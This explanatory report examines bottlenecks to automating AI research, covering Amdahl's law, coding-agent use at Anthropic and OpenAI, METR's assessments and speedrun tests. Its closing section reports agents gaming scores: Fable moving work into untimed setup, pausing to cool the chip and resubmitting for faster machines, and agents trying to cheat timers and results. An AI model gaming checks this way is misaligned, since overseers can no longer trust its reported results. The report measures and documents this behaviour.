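# Bottlenecks to Automating AI Research and the Pace of Deployment

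## What it means to automate AI research, and why one slow step matters

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work, from choosing the questions and writing the code to monitoring training runs and deciding which results to believe. Since 2025, the leading companies have handed a growing share of it to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, have published the most about this change. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

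If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more, progress could speed up a great deal, or only a little if some research steps stay slow and limit the overall pace. Much of the disagreement is about which steps will stay slow. Most of the direct evidence comes from AI companies measuring their own staff by their own methods, so interpreting each result requires knowing who measured it and what they counted.

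### From idea to release

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, took the idea from O*NET, a catalogue of about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks in each. O*NET's closest entry to "AI researcher" is too vague to be useful.

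Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same computing power if it were trained on its texts in a different order. Someone must first decide whether the idea deserves time and chips that other projects could use. People still mostly make this decision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which sorts the company's agent use by Epoch AI's phases, reports that people set the research priorities and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write. AI may still be able to help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

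Design turns the hunch into a plan that specifies which orderings to compare, how small a model to use, and what baseline to measure against. People and AI share this phase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in engineering, people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In research, it reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing what to aim for. Building, which means writing the code and preparing the datasets, is the most automated phase. The agent does the writing under a person's direction and review.

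In the next phase, a person or an AI system has to launch the trial training runs, notice when one goes wrong and keep a large cluster of chips working. Epoch AI also includes serving finished models to customers in this phase. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag, which would normally take a person two to three days. This is a single case, chosen by the company. Chan and colleagues note that large runs require rules of thumb and interventions on the fly, and that data on how well AI helps with them is still limited.

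In the analysis phase, an agent can plot the results and look for patterns across runs, while a person judges whether the new ordering helped or the researcher got lucky. Colleagues then review the findings and decide whether to try the idea on a larger model. If it still helps there, engineers build it into the core training run, which produces the next model, and people decide whether to release that model. Throughout, the staff also need tests that can detect the improvement and infrastructure that works at scale, and they must watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour. OpenAI says that a failure at any point can constrain the entire loop.

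Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction. The staff describe the ratings as their own subjective judgements. They also acknowledge that their list of tasks, which is based on how people work today, could miss progress entirely if AI systems make it in some other way. For instance, an AI system may never need to write a memo.

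### Ability, use and acceleration

Reports on AI R&D often conflate three things: whether an AI system can do a task, whether researchers use it for that task, and whether research as a whole goes faster.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, cites a benchmark on which AI agents did better than people at two-hour research engineering tasks but had lower success rates at eight-hour ones. Models have improved a good deal since, but the report's reservation is mainly that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and that it can take them a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm made the model better.

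Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call R&D automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Even then, people might still do the work, because new tools spread slowly or because regulation requires people to do it.

The widest gap is between how much AI is used and how much it speeds up research. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In April, according to Kwa (2026), the company judged that AI had fallen well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress.

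Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, is the most extreme form of automation. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that does this fully autonomously, and says nobody has achieved it yet. Other writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues therefore prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power.

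The mathematician I. J. Good assumed in 1965 that full automation would accelerate progress, since a machine that could design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. But a fully automated laboratory can still slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last. Full automation may also not be necessary for acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a laboratory in which some tasks always stay with people. Progress there can still accelerate, provided the human share shrinks fast enough and each unit of computing power yields enough additional research.

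### What goes into AI progress

Researchers are the first input, and another is data, which models learn from. Computing power, or compute for short, has three uses. Training compute is used for a model's final training run. Experiment compute is used for trial runs that test research ideas, like those of the small models in the example above. Inference compute is used to run a trained model, whether for customers or for research, so automated researchers run on it. Tadepalli points out that if the stock of inference compute is fixed, giving AI more tasks spreads that compute more thinly and doesn't add automated researchers.

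Much of the research aims to improve algorithmic efficiency, which means reducing the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The reordered training texts would count as such a gain. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In their account, researchers, experiment compute, inference compute and the abilities of existing models produce better algorithms. Those algorithms, along with training compute and data, then determine how capable the next model is.

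How much a shortage of one input slows production depends on whether other inputs can replace it. In Kwa's illustration, butter and margarine are substitutes, so a cook who runs out of one can use the other. Left and right shoes are complements, so a thousand extra left shoes are useless to someone who has run out of right ones. If researchers and experiment compute are complements, a thousand more automated researchers will have to wait for the same chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

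Even researchers may be poor substitutes for one another. The standard economic model of innovation adds up research effort as if it were all of one kind. Tadepalli notes that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and finds that implausible. The same doubt applies to using many copies of a mediocre AI researcher.

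### Amdahl's law

The simplest account of a bottleneck comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers from many processors working in parallel. About 40 per cent of the instructions that computers executed were for data housekeeping, which apparently had to be done in sequence. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might cut that share by half but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit the speedup to between five and seven times, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

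Amdahl's paper contains no equation, but the argument has since acquired one:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a research project lasts five days and an agent can speed up four of them, so p = 0.8. If the agent is ten times as fast as a person (s = 10), those four days shrink to 0.4 of a day, but the fifth still takes a full day. The project now takes 1.4 days, so it goes only about 3.6 times as fast.

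| Speed of the agent (s) | Length of the project | Speed-up of the project | Share of the time in the unautomated day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 3 days | 1.7 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 3.6 | 71% |
| 100 | 1.04 days | 4.8 | 96% |
| unlimited | 1 day | 5 | 100% |

The speed-up cannot exceed 5, however large s is, because the fifth day remains. The last column shows why the unautomated part matters more as the rest gets faster. That part takes up a fifth of the project at first, but nearly three-quarters with an agent ten times as fast. Doubling the agent's speed from there raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.2, while halving the slow day would raise it to 5.6.

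OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. At Anthropic, a large increase in new code has already made human code review a bottleneck.

The law's upper limit on speed-up also holds for groups of AI systems. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed language model teams of different sizes on tasks with more or less sequential structure. Extra agents sped up work most when it could be split into independent parts, and hardly at all when each step depended on the one before. Even on tasks that could be split this way, the teams' speed-up was significantly below the law's limit, although the researchers had assigned the parts in advance to keep coordination simple.

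### When people reorganise the work

Amdahl's formula assumes that a job stays the same size as processors are added. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that it hardly ever does. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors and three physics programs in which 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of the work was sequential. For those programs, the formula limits the speed-up to roughly 110 to 200 times. The group achieved more than 1,000 times on all three because it gave the larger machine larger problems, so the parallel work grew with the number of processors while the sequential work did not.

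A laboratory with fast agents can likewise run a hundred experiments where it used to run ten. Whether this helps depends on what was limiting its research. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) accepts Gustafson's point for routine work, where more agents can do more in the same time, but not for the novel part of a task, which in its model has to wait for human thought. One participant in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online debate about AI forecasts, allows that excellent choices of experiments could partly make up for slow execution, but insists that the slowest step can still hold back the whole process.

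People also reorganise their work when AI speeds up part of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives a simple example in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026). An engineer spends eight hours writing four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. If AI halves the time for a code change, the same work takes six hours, a gain of 33 per cent, which is what Amdahl's formula gives for p = 0.5 and s = 2. But the engineer still works eight hours, and now produces four documents and eight code changes. That would have taken twelve hours without AI, which looks like a gain of 50 per cent. The true gain in value is somewhere between the two, depending on how well the extra code substitutes for extra documents.

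The Amdahl figure is a lower bound here, as long as people know where AI helps them and divide their time accordingly. The gap between the lower and upper bounds also widens as the tools improve. When AI makes code changes five times as fast, METR calculates gains of 67 and 200 per cent. The upper bound overstates AI's benefit most when people take on what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which they do only because AI has made them quick.

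Kwa, who works at METR, applies this kind of reasoning to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that code is worthless without a matching amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, researchers would only have twice as much time for other work, so they could produce at most twice as much useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means that extra code can partly replace other work, that much of it is padding, or that people write it because it has become fun. If code and other work substitute for each other moderately well, and a line of code is worth what it used to be, Kwa calculates that each researcher's output is now 2.83 times what it was, whereas the limit under Amdahl's formula would be 2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, after allowing for less valuable code, though colleagues at METR disagree with some of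 this reasoning.

Research as a whole speeds up less than its researchers do, because it depends on compute as well as people. Under a weighting that Kwa takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, increasing output per researcher to 2.83 times its previous level makes AI R&D 1.77 times as fast.

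## What coding agents do inside AI companies

Kwa's calculation rests on one figure, the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures on spending, running time, experiments, success rates and staff opinion. The companies chose what to publish, and most of it measures activity. Still, the figures show in fair detail what the agents do and where people have to step in.

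### Spending and running time

OpenAI reported in a September post that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day through coding agents, up from modest amounts in January. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI values this use at the API prices it charges outside developers, so the figures don't show what the work cost the company. It also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which covers OpenAI's November follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, gives bills of up to $23,000 a day for the top researchers.

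Spending is a good measure of how much people use agents, but not of what they get out of them. It rises when agents take on more work, but also when researchers switch to a more expensive model or leave an agent retrying the same failed fix overnight. Use is also very uneven, with a roughly twelvefold gap between the median and the 90th percentile in August, so the habits of heavy users are a poor guide to everyone else's.

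OpenAI also compares the agents' total running time with the research staff's total working time. Before June, the agents' total was shorter. By mid-August it was 3.1 times as long, or 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures only time, though Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that it may sound like three additional researchers. Someone who leaves ten agents running for sixteen hours overnight adds twenty agent-workdays to the total, whether or not the agents solve the problem. More researchers now run four or more agents at once. OpenAI's count includes subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts by itself.

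### The work that researchers hand over

In January, the agents wrote mostly research and infrastructure code. By August every category of work had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained tiny. OpenAI measures these shares in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Planning uses few tokens because a decision to scale up an experiment fits in a sentence, while the code for it may run to thousands of lines. The small share for planning therefore doesn't prove that agents have little influence on decisions. Better evidence for that is OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

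Some of the most persuasive evidence in the September post is about how often researchers asked other people for help, because nobody had a reason to inflate those numbers. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions and now spends the time improving its systems. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they asked those questions instead. A researcher who gets an answer from an agent doesn't have to wait for a colleague, but the numbers don't show how good the agents' answers were.

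The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose. In August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, even though the company had restricted some of its training that summer for safety reasons. Researchers were using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, more widely as the number rose. But OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly over the same period, and researchers with more chips would probably have run more experiments anyway. Comparing researchers who had the same compute but used agents to different degrees would help separate the two causes. A quick check also counts as much as a long run, so the number can rise just because agents have made small experiments easy to set up.

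### Success rates

None of this shows whether the agents do what researchers ask. To estimate that, OpenAI uses an AI system to classify the outcome of each task, and sorts the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

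OpenAI says that it has nonetheless reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two findings are compatible because the definition allows any amount of human direction. A system that needs help with most day-long tasks can still meet it, but takes up a good deal of a supervisor's attention.

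The November figures are stricter because they count only tasks completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks this way in October, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. The improvement is fast, but it still leaves people with plenty to do. If a research project consisted of three two-to-four-hour tasks in a row, each with an independent 46 per cent chance of being completed without help, only about one project in ten would finish without human intervention.

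The rates also vary widely by type of work. OpenAI estimates success at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing inference and serving code, the code that runs finished models for users. The second figure counts only tasks completed without help, so the other 75 per cent can include tasks that an agent finished after a person corrected it. Udinmwen's article overstates the result by saying that agents fail 75 per cent of these tasks.

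Because of this variation, a change in what researchers delegate can look like a change in what agents can do. If half of the tasks are monitoring and half are serving code, the success rates above give an overall rate of 52 per cent. If researchers then delegate three monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, the overall rate rises to 65.5 per cent, although the agents have not improved at either. Monitoring is one of the categories that grew notably at OpenAI between January and August, so such a shift could explain part of the rise. Researchers can also lower the rate by trusting agents with harder problems. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this distortion, but two tasks of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

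Anthropic reports that in May 2026, sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, succeeded 76 per cent of the time on the most open-ended tasks, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 46 per cent, because the two companies sort their tasks differently and use different graders. Anthropic calls a task open-ended if nobody has specified it clearly and the engineer can't picture the answer in advance. Such a task can still have a clear test of success. Anthropic's example is the obscure debugging flag that was crashing training jobs, where anyone could see whether the fix had worked. In open-ended research, people may not agree on what would count as success.

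Anthropic uses Claude as the grader, and it counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. OpenAI excludes tasks whose outcome its classifier labels uncertain, which probably removes some of the hardest work to judge. Both methods can miss an error that the researcher also missed. For example, if a researcher accepts a plausible graph that comes from a bug, the session looks like a success. A grader built on the same kind of model as the agent may also miss the same errors as the agent. People could check for this by grading a random sample of the same sessions, ideally some weeks later, when more of the mistakes have been found.

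### Code at Anthropic

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given an estimate of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The company regards the 80 per cent figure as conservative because its system for attributing code has gaps and because some of the remaining code was generated automatically rather than written by hand. According to Chan and colleagues, Google has reported that AI generates half of its new code.

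The share of code that agents write is a poor measure of how much they speed up research, because the speedup also depends on how much of researchers' time goes to coding. By Amdahl's law, an agent that did all of a researcher's coding instantly would make that researcher about 11 per cent faster if coding took up a tenth of their time, and ten times as fast if it took up nine-tenths.

Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat since 2021, so the increase doesn't continue an older trend. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which gives them one less reason to pad their code. Quality is harder to measure, but many of the staff, though not all, believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equal. Anthropic also tested an automated Claude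 reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but human reviewers would still need to catch the rest, and they already have a backlog.

Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the estimate shouldn't be counted as four years of labour saved. The fixes have some value, but they resemble METR's Cadillac tasks more than a discovery about how to train models.

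### What the staff report

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, one of its Claude models, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on regardless, so it should have excluded work they took on only because AI was available. But employees still had to imagine working without AI, and many no longer work that way. One said in an internal discussion that they had not written any code by hand for about five months.

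Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower. It says that many respondents may not have considered the possible biases carefully, and cites METR research in which developers overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

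People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. Chan and colleagues point out that people who get used to AI tools may expect more from a boost before they count it as meaningful, and may leave out a task that AI has taken over completely because they no longer think of it as part of their job. A fourfold median is consistent with Anthropic's judgement in April that its overall progress had fallen well short of doubling, since faster researchers still have to share the available chips.

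### Measuring progress from outside

Spending, code and self-reports all describe the inputs to research. In July, METR (2026) suggested also looking at the output, by checking whether the capabilities of new models were improving faster than before. It would then be difficult to work out how much AI contributed to any acceleration.

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up model development at Anthropic (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed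 about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model capability, built from many benchmarks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that without the unreleased models, one could still argue that capability jumped once, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

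Readers also have to take part of the case on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is still much better evidence than a company's own summary, because outsiders saw the data and could say openly that parts of it were missing. But it does not establish how far the acceleration extends to work without clear answers.

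If the overall pace of progress really has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for capabilities to advance at twice the pace. If researchers and experiment compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, and experiment compute is unchanged, research labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

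Anthropic's staff now informally estimate their uplift at about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to ten. The match is encouraging but only weak confirmation. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calls the figure of ten very uncertain. It comes from squaring the estimated speedup in algorithmic progress, which magnifies any error in that estimate. If algorithms were improving only 1.5 times as fast, the same calculation would put the required uplift at 2.25.

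These uncertainties matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause of the increase. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from them were low. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so whether the company is above or below a doubling can depend on the method used.

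### What companies could measure instead

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, to be used together because each has its own flaws. Some track how much of AI R&D is automated, and others the pace of progress. A third group tracks what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much human oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

| Metric | What it would record | Main difficulty |
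|---|---|---|
| AI performance on R&D tests | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers or picking ideas | Current tests mostly cover software engineering |
| Comparison of teams | Results of people, AI, and people with AI on the same tasks | Skilled participants are expensive |
| Tests of oversight | Share of staged sabotage attempts that the company's systems catch | Doesn't show whether AI would try it unprompted |
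| Misalignment tests | Tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Models may recognise a test |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Doesn't identify the cause of a gain |
| Staff views | Self-reported use and productivity for each kind of task | Answers are subjective |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions about training, compute and release | Staff may understate it |
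| Researchers' time | Time spent on each activity, logged by software | Privacy, and no record of mental effort |
| Defects in AI output | Share of AI-written code and analyses with faults | People disagree about what counts as a fault |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Undetected attempts go uncounted |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Hiring changes for many reasons |
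| Compute use | Division of compute among research activities | Companies need a way to classify it |
| Capital share | Compute as a share of all R&D spending | Companies would have to calculate and report it |
| Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval | Lists need regular updates across teams |

Several of these would fix weaknesses in the figures that companies publish now. The 80 per cent figure for code does not show how much of the working week coding used to take. A log of researchers' time would help to supply that, and would also show whether people had moved from writing code to checking it. A record of defects would help to distinguish useful code from code that someone has to repair later. Chan and colleagues would sort the defects by how much human review each piece of work had received and note how long people took to find them, which would also show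 whether review was getting worse as the volume of work grew.

Other metrics are easy to misread. Chan and colleagues warn that research headcount could stay high, or even rise, despite automation for as long as some essential work still needs people. Capital share should increase as agents take over work from staff, but it would also increase if a company bought more chips for its experiments. The breakdown of compute use helps distinguish these causes, because if automation is responsible, a growing part of the compute should go to running models internally.

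OpenAI has begun to publish measures of this kind. Its November post compares agent use with the cost of human labour, looks at how researchers divide their time, and surveys their views on using AI. It also treats experiments, changed lines of code, and a capability index it calls OpenAI ECI as research outputs. Only the index directly concerns how good the resulting models are, and it has the same attribution problem that METR faced at Anthropic.

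Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research. Safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, especially if an AI system hides its misbehaviour. Neither OpenAI's September post nor Anthropic's June post gives separate productivity figures for the two.

Companies have reasons to keep some of these numbers private. How a company distributes its compute could reveal its research strategy, and a list of sabotage attempts could expose security weaknesses. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Outside researchers could start sooner by estimating headcount and compute use from public sources, and by building the time-tracking software that companies would need.

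## Evaluation: scored tasks and open-ended research

Some of the work that researchers give to agents consists of scored tasks, which a program can grade automatically. For example, a program can test whether a change makes training code faster by running the code, checking that the resulting model is still good enough, and reporting the time. In open-ended research, nobody specifies the question, method, and standard of success in advance, and experts can disagree about whether the finished paper has answered anything. Agents are now very good at many scored tasks and much weaker at open-ended research. How much they can speed up AI R&D therefore depends on how much of that work people can turn into scored tasks, and on whether skill at scored tasks carries over to the rest.

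### Why a cheap check helps

Suppose an agent has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. In twenty attempts, it has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If a program can identify a correct answer, the agent becomes fairly reliable even though most of its attempts fail. Without such a program, someone has to choose among the twenty answers, and a random choice is right only one time in ten.

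The check has to be accurate as well as easy to run, and harder problems require a more accurate check. If the check wrongly passes one failed attempt in twenty and the agent solves the problem one time in ten, about a third of the passing answers are wrong. If the agent solves the problem only one time in a hundred, about five-sixths of them are wrong.

How often an agent can test its ideas depends on how long each test takes and how much it costs. One machine can run a two-minute test 720 times a day. But METR notes that a company may not learn how well a new pretraining algorithm works on a frontier model until it has spent millions of dollars on training compute. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Companies can use small trial runs as a stand-in for full pretraining. METR expects cheaper checks for some other problems, such as making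 post-training more efficient or reducing the cost of running finished models.

A company can also use the same score to train the next model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A company can repeat this thousands of times when the test is automatic, but not when an expert needs several days to judge each attempt.

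Models have improved very quickly at tasks with good checks. Anthropic cites SWE-bench, which gives a model a real bug report and judges the fix with the software project's own tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) tracks METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. When results are especially easy to verify, the tasks can be much longer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents completing software work that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. A compiler is very easy to check because anyone can run thousands of programs through it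 and see which come out wrong.

Models are starting to reach the limits of what these tests can measure. Anthropic quotes METR's judgement that Claude Mythos Preview was near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

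### Speeding up training code

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

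Anthropic warns against taking the 52 as a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have presumably removed most of the obvious waste from the code that trains a flagship model. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative, since both models did the same task. Anthropic gives no figure for what a person could achieve in a week, so the comparison with a person is less informative.

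METR tested agents on code with much less room for improvement, taken from the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight chips as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. According to METR (2026), AI agents were credited with four of the recent records by April.

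To compare agents with people, METR proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. In interviews, two prolific contributors estimated that they had spent about 142 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8 per cent faster. METR combined these interviews with an AI system's estimates for the other records to arrive at about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. If an agent's progress stalls at 1.2 per cent, its horizon is $3,000, the amount a person would need to match it.

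METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and started them from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing that held up. The other four had horizons of between $600 and $3,300. The two strongest, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5 and 1 per cent faster, which is worth one or two human contributions. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work, as METR's recalculation makes plain:

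| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's estimate of the cost of human labour is probably too low. It leaves out much of the time that contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas, and all the work behind the papers they borrowed from. The agents also ran experiments wastefully, and experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most bills, but METR doubts that a more efficient set-up would have raised the maximum speedup. Even the longest horizon is tiny compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that METR estimates people have put into the contest, and METR concludes that agents working alone had contributed little to progress in it. The experiment does not cover people working with agents.

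The maintainer of the speedrun reviewed the two strongest models' changes and would have accepted about 70 per cent of them, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs". A few were better. For example, GPT-5.5 profiled its own training runs and rebuilt the data-loading code, the sort of improvement people often contribute.

A newer model did better in a similar contest. The CIFAR speedrun is a race to train a network on a single chip to classify small pictures with 94 per cent accuracy, and the record stood at 1.98 seconds. In a 2026 test, Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve on the record. Fable cut it by 7.6 per cent, to 1.828 seconds, mainly by training on shrunken pictures at first and full-size ones later. The network then needed more training steps,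 but the early steps were so much faster that the total time still fell.

Researchers had used this trick on larger images, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR contest. The two older models both considered it but never tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 listed it as a candidate, then wrongly claimed that an existing solution already used something similar. Fable arrived at some form of it in four of its five attempts. The models therefore differed in whether they tested the idea, which is a small piece of research judgement.

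One drawback of using contests with a public history as tests is that the answers may be in a model's training data. When METR started agents from a NanoGPT record set in 2024, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that people had found after that record. METR excluded those runs from its results. It also started agents from a newer record, and found no sign that any model had information about the records that followed.

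### Gaming the score

The scoring program credited Fable with a gain of about 22 per cent in the CIFAR contest, but after an audit the gain from its best run was 7.6 per cent. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, where an agent raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

Fable gamed the timing in several ways. The clock ran only during training, so Fable prepared the altered pictures for the whole run during the untimed set-up phase. It added a 60-second pause before the timed part to let the chip cool, which saved about 9 milliseconds. It also submitted the same code repeatedly in the hope of getting a faster machine. In its notes, Fable used the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm and the low-level code, so it separated the two kinds of gain to some extent, although it treated the early preparation of pictures as fair. In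 several attempts, the gaming began only after Fable had finished its legitimate work and an automatic message prompted it to continue, so a longer run can produce more false gains rather than more real ones.

Agents also tried to cheat on both the timing and the result in early versions of METR's NanoGPT task. METR responded by putting the timer in a file that agents could not edit, having a protected program calculate the model's error, and checking that the model was still untrained when the clock started. Other cases were harder to classify. Opus 4.8 made training stop the first time the error reached the target, and GPT-5.5 froze part of the network when the error came within about a thousandth of it. The maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable but would have rejected both changes as brittle.

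An agent can also mistake chance for progress. Suppose the running time of the same code varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent. If an agent tries twenty useless changes and keeps the fastest, that change will on average look more than 0.9 per cent faster, which is about the size of the real gains in METR's experiment. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 both appeared to make progress on NanoGPT, but the gains vanished when METR reran each solution more than 40 times.

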